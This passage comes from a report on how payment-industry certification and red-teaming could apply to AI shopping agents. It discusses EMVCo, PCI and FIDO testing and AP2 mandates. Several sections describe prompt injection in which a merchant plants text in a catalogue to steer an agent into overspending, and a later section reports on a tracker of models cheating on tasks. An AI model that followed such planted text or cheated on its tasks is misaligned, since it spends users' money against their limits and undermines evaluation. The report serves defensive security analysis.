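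For each level, the vendor hires a laboratory, which runs EMVCo's test plan with a qualified tool and reports the results. If the report shows that the product conforms, EMVCo issues a Letter of Approval. These are conformance tests, much like the AP2 test vectors, and a terminal can pass them all without anyone having tried to break into it.

Chips also go through a security evaluation, which the chip's maker must request before the card that will contain the chip can enter functional approval, according to EMVCo's *Card & Mobile*. Under EMVCo's *Chip & Platform Approval Process*, the maker registers the chip, pays EMVCo's fee and asks its laboratory to send in the evaluation report. The report must contain an analysis of the chip's vulnerabilities and the results of penetration testing, in which the laboratory attacks the chip. If the report doesn't meet the requirements, EMVCo works with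 the laboratory until it does. Auditors may also have to inspect the sites where the maker develops and produces the chip.

According to EMVCo's *EMV® Security* (2025), EMVCo had issued more than 2,300 security certificates by May 2025 and recognised 14 laboratories. It publishes a chip's certificate only if the maker asks. A chip missing from the published list may have failed, may never have been submitted, or may have a certificate that its maker chose to keep private. The number of certificates therefore doesn't show how often products fail.

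An approved terminal still has to work with the systems behind it, so in Level 3 testing, testers connect it to the shop's payment infrastructure and run whole transactions. The card networks write the test plans because each network has its own rules. A payment agent needs a similar stage because two verifiers can each calculate correctly and still let the agent overspend, as in the $320 grocery example.

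A Level 1 approval letter for a terminal lasts four years, and EMVCo approves contactless readers that work only at reduced range for three years. To have its approval renewed, a product must meet current requirements, which may be stricter than those it originally met.

EMVCo also approves some software-only products, such as the 3-D Secure server, which helps check that the person using a card online is the cardholder. Two approval letters listed in Pay.nl's *EMVCo 3D Secure Server Product* were each valid for just under two years. An AP2 verifier is similar, since it too receives structured messages and must handle them correctly. EMVCo's security evaluations also cover the software that phones use for payments in shops, including software development kits, fingerprint checks and tools that protect code against tampering. Laboratories could probably adapt these methods to AP2's trusted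 surface and to the code that protects an agent's key.

### How a PIN terminal passes PCI testing

The PCI Security Standards Council, another body set up by the card networks, runs the security evaluation of terminals, which EMVCo's approval doesn't include. The council also owns the data-security standard for merchants (PCI DSS). Its PIN Transaction Security (PTS) programme tests whether a thief could, for example, open a terminal and record the PINs that customers type. The council's *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020) describes the process in unusual detail.

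The vendor first answers "yes" or "not applicable" to each requirement. The Council does not accept a report that contains a "no". The requirements cover the terminal's casing, its software, the way its components fit together, its network connections, and its handling from the factory onwards. The vendor gives the laboratory three working terminals, equipment to simulate PIN payments, documentation of every function that outside programmers can use, and records of past changes. It must also explain how to enter the terminal's special modes, including those for loading keys. The testers therefore know far more than an ordinary thief would.

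The laboratory then runs every applicable test on a single version of the terminal. It also sends the terminal large numbers of malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and must explain in its report which inputs it tried and why. If it finds a fault that requires changing the hardware or firmware, the vendor must submit the terminal for a new test cycle and pay again. The Council does not grant partial approvals.

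After a successful cycle, the laboratory sends its report directly to the Council so the vendor can't edit it. The Council has 14 days to raise questions, and a further seven days after each satisfactory set of answers. It bases its decision only on the laboratory's report. If it approves the terminal, it lists the exact model, hardware and firmware on its website. The listing also records who can change the messages on the terminal's screen ("prompt control"), because a false message could trick a customer into typing a PIN where a thief can read it. The trusted surface in AP2 carries the same risk when an agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen.

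The public sees little of what goes wrong before approval. A laboratory may examine a terminal informally and give the vendor a list of faults to fix before the formal test begins. The laboratory also needs the vendor's written consent to release a report to the Council, so a vendor can presumably keep a bad one private. The guide strongly recommends that the vendor return to the same laboratory after a change but doesn't require it. By the standard of neutrality set out earlier, PTS does well on who writes and runs the tests but less well on publication.

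For each newly approved terminal model, the laboratory gives the Council two more terminals. The Council stores them securely so that investigators can use them to find out what happened if someone later invents a new attack or compromises the model in a shop.

### What happens when an approved terminal changes

A vendor that changes an approved terminal must send the details to a laboratory. If the change is minor and doesn't harm security, the laboratory writes to the Council, which can add the new version to the listing. A change that affects the security requirements needs a further evaluation, which the Council calls a "delta". Vendors can reserve part of a version number, known as a wildcard, for changes that do not affect security. Every January, they must attest that they have not changed the firmware, have made only changes covered by the wildcard, or have submitted their changes.

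Since version 6 of the requirements, firmware has had its own expiry date. Firmware approved in 2020 expired at the end of 2022 unless a laboratory re-evaluated it. This shorter evaluation covers the areas where software becomes outdated fastest, such as remote access, the separation of applications, and how the vendor looks for and discloses vulnerabilities.

The PCI PTS POI security requirements change too. *Just Published* (Malone, 2025) announced version 7.0, with 59 changed requirements, including new ones for biometric sensors and third-party apps. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) allowed vendors to use version 6 for new approvals until 30 June 2026, and those approvals last until April 2032.

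A terminal still works after its approval expires, but the PCI Security Standards Council moves it to a separate list. Version 4 terminals have been on that list since 30 April 2024, according to the Council's *Approved PTS Devices*. The Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?* explains that each card network decides whether shops may keep buying or using terminals whose approval has expired.

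### Authenticators and key stores

The FIDO Alliance certifies authenticators, such as the security keys and phone components that hold a user's login key and sign when the user touches a sensor. Each certification level is meant to withstand different attacks. Level 1 mainly covers phishing and break-ins at the websites where the user has accounts. Level 2 covers malware that has taken over the device's operating system, so the key has to be in a protected area. Level 3 covers attacks on the circuit board by someone who has the device, and Level 3+ covers attacks on the chip itself. For Level 1, the Alliance itself reviews the maker's answers to a questionnaire. An accredited laboratory evaluates products from Level 2 upwards.

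FIPS 140-3, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers cryptographic modules, which store keys and use them to sign or encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test each module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart validates the results. A validation normally lasts five years. The standard has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave physical evidence, Level 3 requires the module to detect tampering and respond to it, and Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use extreme temperatures or voltages.

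Each certification would support part of an authority claim. If a shopper approves the $300 grocery mandate with a certified authenticator, a verifier has good reason to believe that nobody copied the shopper's key. If the agent's key is in a validated module, it would be hard for a thief to extract. But either device could still sign a mandate for the wrong purchase, because an authenticator signs whatever the trusted surface gives it and a module signs whatever an authorised program requests.

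### How evaluators score an attack

No laboratory can show that a product resists every attack, so certification schemes specify how strong an attacker the product must withstand. Many use the Common Criteria, an international framework for security evaluation in which attack potential is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), the evaluators' manual, lists the points for each factor.

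| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
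| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Companies share "restricted" knowledge under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few people hold "critical" knowledge. The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works, and the easiest of these attacks determines the product's rating.

| Total for the easiest attack | Attack potential needed | The product resists attackers with |
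|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic potential |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic potential |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate potential |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High potential |

Smart-card evaluators use a version with different point values and score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card. EMVCo aims for "High" resistance on this scale in its security evaluations, where the scale applies. PCI's terminal requirements also distinguish finding an attack from carrying it out. Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* lists two of their thresholds as 26 points in total, with at least 13 for carrying out the attack, and 20 points in total, with at least 10 for carrying it out.

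### Scoring text planted in a shop's catalogue

Suppose a dishonest merchant uses a product description to persuade a shopping agent to buy an $80 camera for a user who wanted to spend at most $50. The user's mandate has a loose limit, as in Aviv and colleagues' demonstration, so the verifier accepts the purchase. The table scores this attack and an invented but typical attack on a payment chip, using the general Common Criteria points for both.

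| Factor | Text in a catalogue | Attack on a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A week: 1 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| **Total** | **4** | **27** |

The chip would earn the top rating if its easiest attack were this difficult. The shopping agent would earn no rating because the merchant's attack on it is so much easier. The merchant writes the attack in ordinary language, which takes some familiarity with how agents respond to text but no training in electronics or cryptography. The only equipment needed is a laptop and a seller's account. The merchant can practise on the same agent that customers use, and shoppers' agents visit the catalogue on their own.

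These scores are judgments. Debi and colleagues' hidden instruction worked in every trial, which suggests that attacking a weak model would take less than a week. A more resistant model might take an expert a month, which would raise the score to 4 + 6 = 10, just enough for the agent to qualify as resistant to Basic attackers. The goal also has to be fixed beforehand. If the merchant wanted a payment to a shop missing from the user's list, a working verifier would refuse it, and there would be no successful attack to score.

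The points also suit hardware better than language models. If the planted text fools one agent in fifty and the attempts are independent, the merchant needs 149 visits for a 95% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95. The manual treats access as "difficult" when an attack needs 100 or more samples of the product. The evaluator should not count each visiting agent as a sample, because the merchant makes no extra effort for the 149th visitor, but should score the window as unlimited and report the success rate separately. Counting visits as samples would add 10 points, for a total of 14, and the agent would be rated resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers even though it fails once in every fifty visits.

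Smart-card evaluators score repeating an attack separately from developing it, and doing the same for planted text makes the weakness clearer. A thief who has learned to break one chip still has to obtain and work on the next card, whereas a merchant can copy a successful text into a thousand product descriptions in minutes. Planted text would therefore score far below a minimum like PCI's 13 points for carrying out the attack, however long the first version took to write.

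### When AI supplies the expertise

The manual acknowledges that attackers can substitute one factor for another, such as by using better software to save time. Capable AI models make such substitutions much easier. OpenAI's attack model GPT‑Red, for instance, found working attacks far more often than human contestants did.

The resistant shopping agent scored 10 because an expert needed a month. With a tool like GPT‑Red, a proficient person might find a working text in a day, which scores 0 for time and 3 for expertise. But OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red internal, so it counts as "bespoke" equipment, which the manual defines to include software whose distribution is restricted. That adds 7 points, so the total is again 10.

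If someone then releases a comparable tool to the public, it becomes standard equipment and the score falls to 3. The agent loses its rating although neither its code nor its model has changed. An evaluator would therefore have to record which attack tools were publicly available on the day of the test. An approving body would also need a way to reopen a certificate when a much stronger tool comes out, because an expiry date four years away would probably come too late.

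AI would weaken the chip's score less than the shopping agent's. If AI allowed a layman to carry out the chip attack in a week, the score would fall from 27 to 15. It would fall no further because the attacker would still need restricted documents, several cards and bespoke laboratory equipment. Nearly all the difficulty of attacking the shopping agent lies in skill and time, which AI could reduce. Designers can make attacks harder in ways that depend less on skill and time by limiting what a fooled agent can do. For example, more persuasive text does not help an attacker get past a verifier that enforces a list of allowed shops, although a capable model may also be good at finding bugs in the verifier's code.

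### What the FIDO Alliance is doing about agents

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two lines of work on agents. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how users delegate actions to agents and how services can recognise an agent that acts for a real user. Its initial chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The existing Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents.

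The payments group started with two donated specifications, AP2 from Google and Verifiable Intent from Mastercard. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, describes them as complementary. AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent and verify it as evidence. The group will review and develop both, so the final specifications may differ from the versions researchers have analysed.

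Neither group has announced a certification programme for agents, and FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists the work under way as specifications, technical profiles and best practices. The Alliance evidently has certification in mind. Kaushik sees an opportunity to reuse its existing certifications, and the Alliance argues elsewhere that the value of standards depends on "consistent, verifiable implementation", which its certification programmes are meant to check. But it would be premature to certify products against AP2 v0.2, which is inconsistent even about the name of a mandate's type.

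The Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, made a similar point in September in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He writes that it is still unresolved who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

### EMVCo's draft framework

EMVCo said in November 2025 that it was working on payments by agents, and on 1 September 2026 it published a draft framework for comment (EMVCo, 2026). The draft focuses on card payments where the user's permission has to last, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. It mainly proposes a shared layer called Intent Services, where the companies involved in a payment could register what a consumer authorised, look it up and keep it current before, during and after a purchase. Intent Services would complement signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent.

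PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* explains the idea with the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget, which a fourth purchase may exceed. A shared record would give separate verifiers the same running total, which they otherwise lack.

A tester would still need to try simultaneous purchases against such a service, as in the $320 case. It would also be an attractive target, because anyone who altered its records could raise the limit for every verifier at once. For both reasons, Intent Services would be well suited to laboratory testing once a specification exists.

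EMVCo may later add an indicator that marks a payment as made by an agent, and Know Your Agent capabilities, which would identify the agent and pass on information about it. In an interview published by EMVCo, Clinton Allen, who chairs its task force on agents, cites the risk of fragmented standards as a reason to work with other bodies. The framework is a consultation document that nobody has to adopt. EMVCo's announcement does not mention testing or approving agents.

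The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* that the three companies launched a joint Know-Your-Agent framework in September to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents, while each company keeps its own risk controls. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports pilots of Know-Your-Agent controls by Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys. Identifying agents helps merchants block impostors, but a genuine agent can still follow instructions planted in a catalogue.

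The changes that Malone highlights in PCI's latest terminal requirements do not concern AI agents. FIPS 140-3 and the Common Criteria can cover a key store or software that an agent uses, but neither appears to have a programme for payment agents. As of early December 2026, none of these bodies seems to have announced a test or approval programme for an agent's authority to pay. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when someone turns broad objectives into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. FIDO and EMVCo are still working on the requirements.

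The companies developing standards for agents have a stronger conflict of interest than card networks have in terminal testing. Card networks can judge terminals fairly impartially because other companies make most of them. Mastercard and Visa chair the group that writes the payment specifications for agents, but they also promote their own protocols. Google and OpenAI help lead the authentication group while building shopping agents. These companies' expertise is valuable, but a certification programme would need rules to stop any of them from removing a test that its own product fails.

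### What would carry over to agents

Much of this certification process would suit agents with little change. An owner could recognise laboratories for testing attacks on agents, as EMVCo does for chips, but the auditors would have to examine different skills, because a laboratory that is excellent at probing circuits may know little about prompt injection. The owner could also qualify the attack tools, which would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

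PCI's exact listings are a good model for defining the target of evaluation. A listing for a shopping agent would have to identify the language model, its instructions, the tools it can call, the gateway's rules and the arrangement of agents and servers around it. When a terminal depends on separately approved components, PCI sensibly has the whole terminal's approval expire as soon as any component's approval does. The same rule could apply to a shopping agent that relied on another company's wallet and gateway.

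Attacker levels would also apply to AI agents if laboratories measured success rates as well. A certificate could then state that the verifier resisted attacks by experts with full documentation, and give the share of attempts in which the language model followed planted instructions.

Laboratory certification depends on the product staying the same, which is the hardest condition to reproduce with AI agents. A terminal's firmware may go three years between full reviews, during which an agent that changed every week would go through about 156 versions. If each change needed a laboratory's letter and the Council then took its full 14 days, two newer versions would be in use before the first one was approved. Changes can also come from outside, such as when the company that hosts the language model updates it or a merchant adds a tool that the agent can call.

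PCI's wildcard would not solve this, because it works only if someone can tell which changes are harmless. With a language model, that is hard to judge from the size of the change. The camera attack, for example, depended on a small edit to one sub-agent's instructions.

Storing samples is also harder. The Council can keep two terminals in a secure room for years, but a hosted model may become unavailable when its owner retires it. A laboratory would need the owner to preserve the tested version and give investigators access to it. The laboratory would also have to save the prompts, tool descriptions and web pages used in the test.

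The deterministic parts of the system change more slowly. Certificates for a wallet's budget check, the code that protects the agent's key and the consent screen could each last a year or more, with a new evaluation when the code changes. If a vendor replaced the language model in the grocery agent, the certificate for the $300 budget check could remain valid, but the laboratory would have to attack the agent again to measure how often a product description can steer it.

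## Compliance audits, network enrolment and commissioned attack tests

A laboratory certificate describes a product, but it doesn't show how well the company running that product guards its keys, who can edit the gateway's rules, or what happens when somebody attacks the whole business. Payment companies check these things in other ways. Assessors audit them against a security standard, card networks vet the agents they admit, and some companies hire testers to attack their systems. The maker of a payment agent may well offer any of these as evidence that the agent is safe.

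### How a PCI DSS assessment works

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the main set of security rules for companies that handle card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the standard and also approves PIN terminals. According to PCI SSC's *Does the PCI DSS apply to acquirers?* (2013), the standard applies to any entity that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. That includes merchants, payment processors and acquirers, the banks that accept card payments on merchants' behalf.

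PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), currently at version 4.0.1, sets requirements in areas such as network security, encryption, access to data, software development and logging, and procedures for testing them. An assessor examines settings and documents, interviews employees and watches how they work. The assessment covers an organisation and the systems that handle its card data, so it does not give a shopping agent the kind of product approval that a terminal receives.

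Smaller merchants may be able to assess themselves with a questionnaire, while larger ones may need a security firm to assess them on site, according to PYMNTS's *Beyond The Buzzword*. In an on-site assessment, a Qualified Security Assessor trained and listed by PCI SSC writes a Report on Compliance. A merchant that assesses itself fills in a form such as PCI SSC's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) and signs the attestation. Either way, the merchant pays for the work, and the results normally go to its acquirer or the card networks, not the public.

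The council writes the rules but leaves enforcement to the card networks. PCI SSC's *Does the PCI Security Standards Council enforce compliance?* (2012) explains that each network decides which companies must comply. Each network also sets its own fines and decides who has to prove compliance and how, so two companies with the same security may face different checks.

PCI DSS includes some adversarial testing. According to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, an unofficial copy of one requirement, a qualified tester must attack the company's network from inside at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to infrastructure or applications. The tester may be an employee if they are organisationally independent, and doesn't need the council's approval. Service providers that separate their card systems from the rest of their network must run attack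 tests on that separation every six months, according to PCI SSC's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

These rules let the company define the testing method and, in practice, make the first judgment about whether a change is significant. In Aviv and colleagues' camera attack, somebody had loosened one rule in a sub-agent's prompt. Few companies would order a new penetration test for an edit that small. Testers also usually have a different target, the card database, because the standard exists to protect card data. Getting an agent to buy the wrong camera doesn't require access to that database.

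### What the council advises about AI

The only obligation in PCI SSC's *AI Principles* (September 2025) is that companies must deploy AI systems in compliance with whichever PCI standards already apply to them. If an agent handles card numbers, the ordinary rules on encryption, access and logging therefore apply to it, even if its workings are hard to understand.

The other principles are advice, and several would help a tester of payment agents. The council recommends giving an AI system its own credentials, which the company can trace and revoke, and tying them to the system so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. AP2 similarly names the agent's key in an open mandate. The council also advises companies to protect AI systems against attacks meant to cause fraudulent payments, to keep validating the systems after deployment, and to treat them as potential malicious insiders when planning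 for incidents.

The advice on logs could help most in a dispute. Where possible, companies should record enough to audit the prompts an AI system received and the reasoning behind its output. In the camera attack, a log of the user's conversation with the agent would contain the $50 limit that the mandates and receipts lacked.

In October 2026 the council added a longer document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, which also covers attacks that use AI against ordinary systems. It is advisory too. IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), a reprint of the council's announcement, states that PCI standards take precedence over the guidance wherever they differ.

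Before companies extensively test an AI system's ordinary functions, they should run adversarial tests to see whether someone can bypass its restrictions, according to the new guidance described in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026). They should also enforce those restrictions through independent controls, such as identity management and network isolation. AP2's designers followed the same reasoning when they kept language models out of the checks.

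The guidance also advises against combining sensitive data, outside communications and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system, but a shopping agent typically needs all three. It holds a means of payment, talks to merchants and reads web pages that anyone may have written. Pogorelec writes that the council recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions in such cases. This limits what a single fooled agent can do, but it also creates new places to attack. Aviv and colleagues found threats that arise when sub-agents pass work to one another, so a company that follows the advice still has to test the divided system.

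The guidance allows either a person to approve each task or the AI system to act alone. A system acting alone must be monitored and limited to permitted actions, with defined triggers for shutting it down and procedures for reversing what it did. For agents that can see unencrypted cardholder data, the council calls for explicit human approval of actions involving that data. An agent that buys concert tickets while its user is asleep can't wait for approval, so its designers have a strong reason to keep the card number hidden from it.

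Instead of a card number, a company can give an agent a token, a substitute number that is useless outside its intended setting. This may reduce the part of the company that an assessor has to examine, but according to Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools*, it doesn't remove the duty to comply. An agent that never sees a card number puts card data at less risk and may fall outside the audit entirely, although it can spend the user's money as freely as before.

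Assessors may use AI themselves. The council issued advice on this in March 2025. PCI SSC's *New Guidance* mentions reviewing documents and drafting reports as suitable tasks, but warns of false positives and incorrect assumptions. The standard may also change. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the council collected comments on version 4.0.1 from 3 June to 20 July 2026.

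### A compliant company and an unauthorised payment

Suppose a wallet company has passed its PCI DSS assessment. It encrypts card numbers, restricts who can read them, keeps good logs and hires penetration testers every year. It also acts as the credential provider for the $300 grocery mandate. Its budget check relies on the caller for the amount already spent, as AP2's sample code does. If the caller always reports zero, the company will approve all three purchases, which total $320.

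No card number leaked, and everyone who handled the data had permission to do so. The assessor could have done excellent work and still found no reason to fail the company. *AI Principles* briefly suggests limits on total spending, merchants and how long a credential remains usable, but describes them as "beyond the scope of PCI requirements".

Requirement 6.2.4 of PCI DSS comes closer. It obliges companies that write their own software to guard against attacks on business logic, in which someone misuses a program's normal functions. A thorough assessor could ask how the developers protected the budget check. But the standard doesn't define a correct budget check, so the assessor would need AP2 or another specification to decide whether this one was wrong.

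Auditors also lack the record they would need, because merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, as PYMNTS reported in October 2026. A month earlier, six banks had called for AI purchases to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Under EMVCo's draft, the proposed Intent Services would store part of this record, including "lifecycle and state information" that could show whether a permission was still live at the time of a purchase.

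With such a record, an auditor could draw a random sample of payments and compare each with the user's instructions. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 1% of payments went beyond what users had allowed, a sample of 50 would contain at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39.

The auditor would need to check 299 payments for a 95% chance of finding the problem. Even then, someone would have to judge whether a gift card counts as groceries, and the auditor would find the problem only after users had lost money.

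### How Visa and Mastercard admit agents

The card networks have their own ways of deciding which agents to trust. Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, and Visa's, Intelligent Commerce, both date from 2025. *Agentic Commerce*, a white paper from the vendor Payhuddle, describes the programmes as built on tokens, agent registration and spending controls.

Both networks admit agents in much the same way. The company behind an agent registers with the network and supplies a public key. When a user adds a card, the network replaces the card number with a token for that agent to use. The agent signs its request to a merchant, and the merchant or its security provider looks up the registered key to check the signature.

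Registration establishes who is responsible for an agent, which helps when something goes wrong. A network that has a contract with the company can investigate and, presumably, withdraw its access. A token limited to one agent is also of little use to a thief. But a registered agent that follows instructions planted in a catalogue still signs its purchases correctly, so the signature does not reveal the manipulation.

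The networks disclose much less about how they decide which agents to admit. They publish protocols, developer guides and technical methods for recognising registered agents. Neither seems to have published the attacks an agent must withstand before admission, a pass mark, or the number of agents it has refused. They may run demanding tests in private, but a merchant can't know whether a network attacks every applicant's agent or mainly confirms the company's identity. EMVCo, which Visa and Mastercard partly own, discloses considerably more about how laboratories evaluate payment chips.

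The networks also have mixed incentives. They have good reason to keep bad agents out, because they set the rules on who bears fraud losses and because frequent fraud would discourage people from using agents at all. But they earn money from payments and compete to attract agents to their programmes, and refusing an applicant sends it to a rival.

### A checklist that merchants run on themselves

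Merchants join these schemes too, and Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes what the company asks them to test. A merchant first tries its site with several kinds of agent, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, AI-controlled browsers, and programs that read only a page's code. The merchant then works through 22 areas at three levels.

Most of the 22 are meant to make sales possible. At the first level, the merchant confirms that agents can find products, change a basket, recover from errors and complete a checkout. The second level adds loyalty points, returns and agent signatures. The third is for merchants that let agents buy through a dedicated programming interface.

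About five areas directly concern agents' authority to pay. They include checks on agents' signatures and payment credentials, and checks on the Verifiable Intent chain for merchants in Agent Pay. In the most relevant area, "Intent registration and validation", the merchant records what a user wants, checks that the limits hold, and confirms that its system rejects a purchase outside them.

That is a sound test, but Mastercard describes it in one line and leaves the choice of cases to the merchant. With a $150 ceiling, one merchant might try a $5,000 purchase, see it refused and record a pass. Another might try $150.01, then two simultaneous purchases, then a purchase under a mandate the user had cancelled. Both would report completing the same test. The merchant also chooses when to run it and has an incentive to stop at the first success, so the checklist is more useful as a guide for developers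 than as evidence for outsiders.

### Attacks on live banks

Bank supervisors have gone much further with threat-led penetration testing, in which a bank hires people to attack its live systems using methods that researchers have seen criminals or foreign states use. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the exercise, so it also tests whether the staff who defend the bank notice the attack.

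The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that national authorities could adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, legally requires the financial institutions that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. The ECB has since revised TIBER-EU to match DORA.

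| | CBEST | TIBER-EU tests under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the scenarios | An outside intelligence firm proposes them, and the bank and its regulators agree the scope | An outside intelligence firm proposes them, the bank's control team selects at least three, and the authority approves the plan |
| Who supplies the attackers | An accredited company that the bank hires | Usually an outside company that the bank hires; some institutions may use their own staff, but not for every third test |
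| Who sees the report | The bank and its regulators | The bank and the authority, which issues an attestation |
| What the public sees | Common weaknesses, without the banks' names | Usually nothing about an individual test |

This arrangement deals well with some conflicts of interest. The bank pays for the test, but it can't limit the test to its strongest systems because the supervisor has a say in the scope. It also can't hide the results, because the supervisor receives them along with a plan for repairs. The EU's detailed rules also give the attackers at least twelve weeks for the active part of the test, far longer than most players spend on a public contest.

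For payment agents, the main attraction of a threat-led test is that it uses real systems. It could show whether a bank's fraud controls would stop a payment, which researchers who attack a copy of AP2 have to guess. For example, the intelligence firm might describe a gang that plants text in product catalogues, and the attackers would then use test customers' agents to try to spend beyond a budget that the bank's wallet enforces.

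DORA covers banks, payment institutions and other financial companies, and its tests concentrate on their critical functions, so it would not automatically cover every company involved in an agent's payment. A technology company that makes a shopping agent may fall outside it, as will most merchants. If a bank depends on that technology company for a critical function, the test may have to include the company, and the bank is responsible for securing its participation. But if a customer uses an agent that the bank did not supply, the bank may have no contract with the agent's maker.

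Realistic attack tests depend on secrecy, because a bank would not agree to attacks on its live systems if the full report were then published under its name. If a bank has already tested how its wallet handles an agent that has been tricked, outsiders probably wouldn't know, and other wallet companies couldn't learn from the details.

### Hiring someone to attack an agent

A company outside banking can commission a similar but smaller exercise. Security firms now sell attacks on AI systems, usually called red-teaming. The contract sets the target, the goals, the forbidden actions and the time allowed. For an agent that buys groceries, the company might provide test accounts at two shops, ask the attackers to get a payment sent to a third, and forbid them to touch customers' data.

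The results depend heavily on those terms. A firm with access to the agent's prompts and the payment ledger may quickly find faults that an outsider would miss after weeks of testing. The customer usually controls the report and may publish a favourable summary without mentioning that the wallet was out of scope. It can also fix the faults, commission a second test and show only the second report. Fixing and retesting is a sensible way to improve a product, but a merchant can learn little from the second report about how many faults new attackers would find.

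The AIUC-1 standard is an attempt to turn such testing into a certificate. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works on insurance for AI agents. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which suits agents better than the multi-year cycles of payment hardware. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also offers the certification. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists the subjects covered as data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks.

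Combining an audit with attacks improves on a questionnaire. Sensiba, which sells the audits, calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification for agents. The vendor chooses its auditor, while AIUC runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors, with no outside accreditation body above it. An insurer has good reason to avoid certifying weak agents, since it may have to pay for their mistakes, but it also has reason to want many customers.

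The vendor also has considerable freedom to choose which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. A company could presumably certify its customer-service agent and leave out its purchasing agent. Three thousand failed attempts to make an agent insult a customer would not show whether it keeps to a $300 budget. For a payment agent, a merchant would want to know whether the prompts tried to cause a payment, whether the wallet and gateway were connected, and whether anyone checked the ledger.

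Outsiders can also test models without being hired by a vendor. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in early December 2026, measures how often models from competing companies cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. It publishes comparable results and names the models that do badly, with cheating rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. However, it does not measure authority to pay. A model that never cheats may still accept a false product description, and the tracker does not test the verifier that receives the model's mandate. A tracker for payment agents could hide the models' names from the attackers, as Gray Swan (2025) did in an earlier contest, but its tests would have to include purchases from test shops to measure anything useful.

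### How the brief changes what testers find

Whoever commissions an attack test has to tell the attackers what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions only told attackers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and listed its subcategories. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm may therefore differ greatly in their instructions and time limits.

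They then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real briefs, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail:

5 × 3 × 3 = 45 briefs.

An attacking language model wrote 100 prompts for each brief. These prompts failed as written, so the researchers used a standard automated method to refine them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacking model, the refinement method and the model that judged success stayed the same throughout.

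The vaguest and most specific briefs produced more successful attacks than those in between, and short and long briefs produced more than medium-length ones. Attackers succeeded more often when they received examples of harm and less often when they received an explicit definition of it. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

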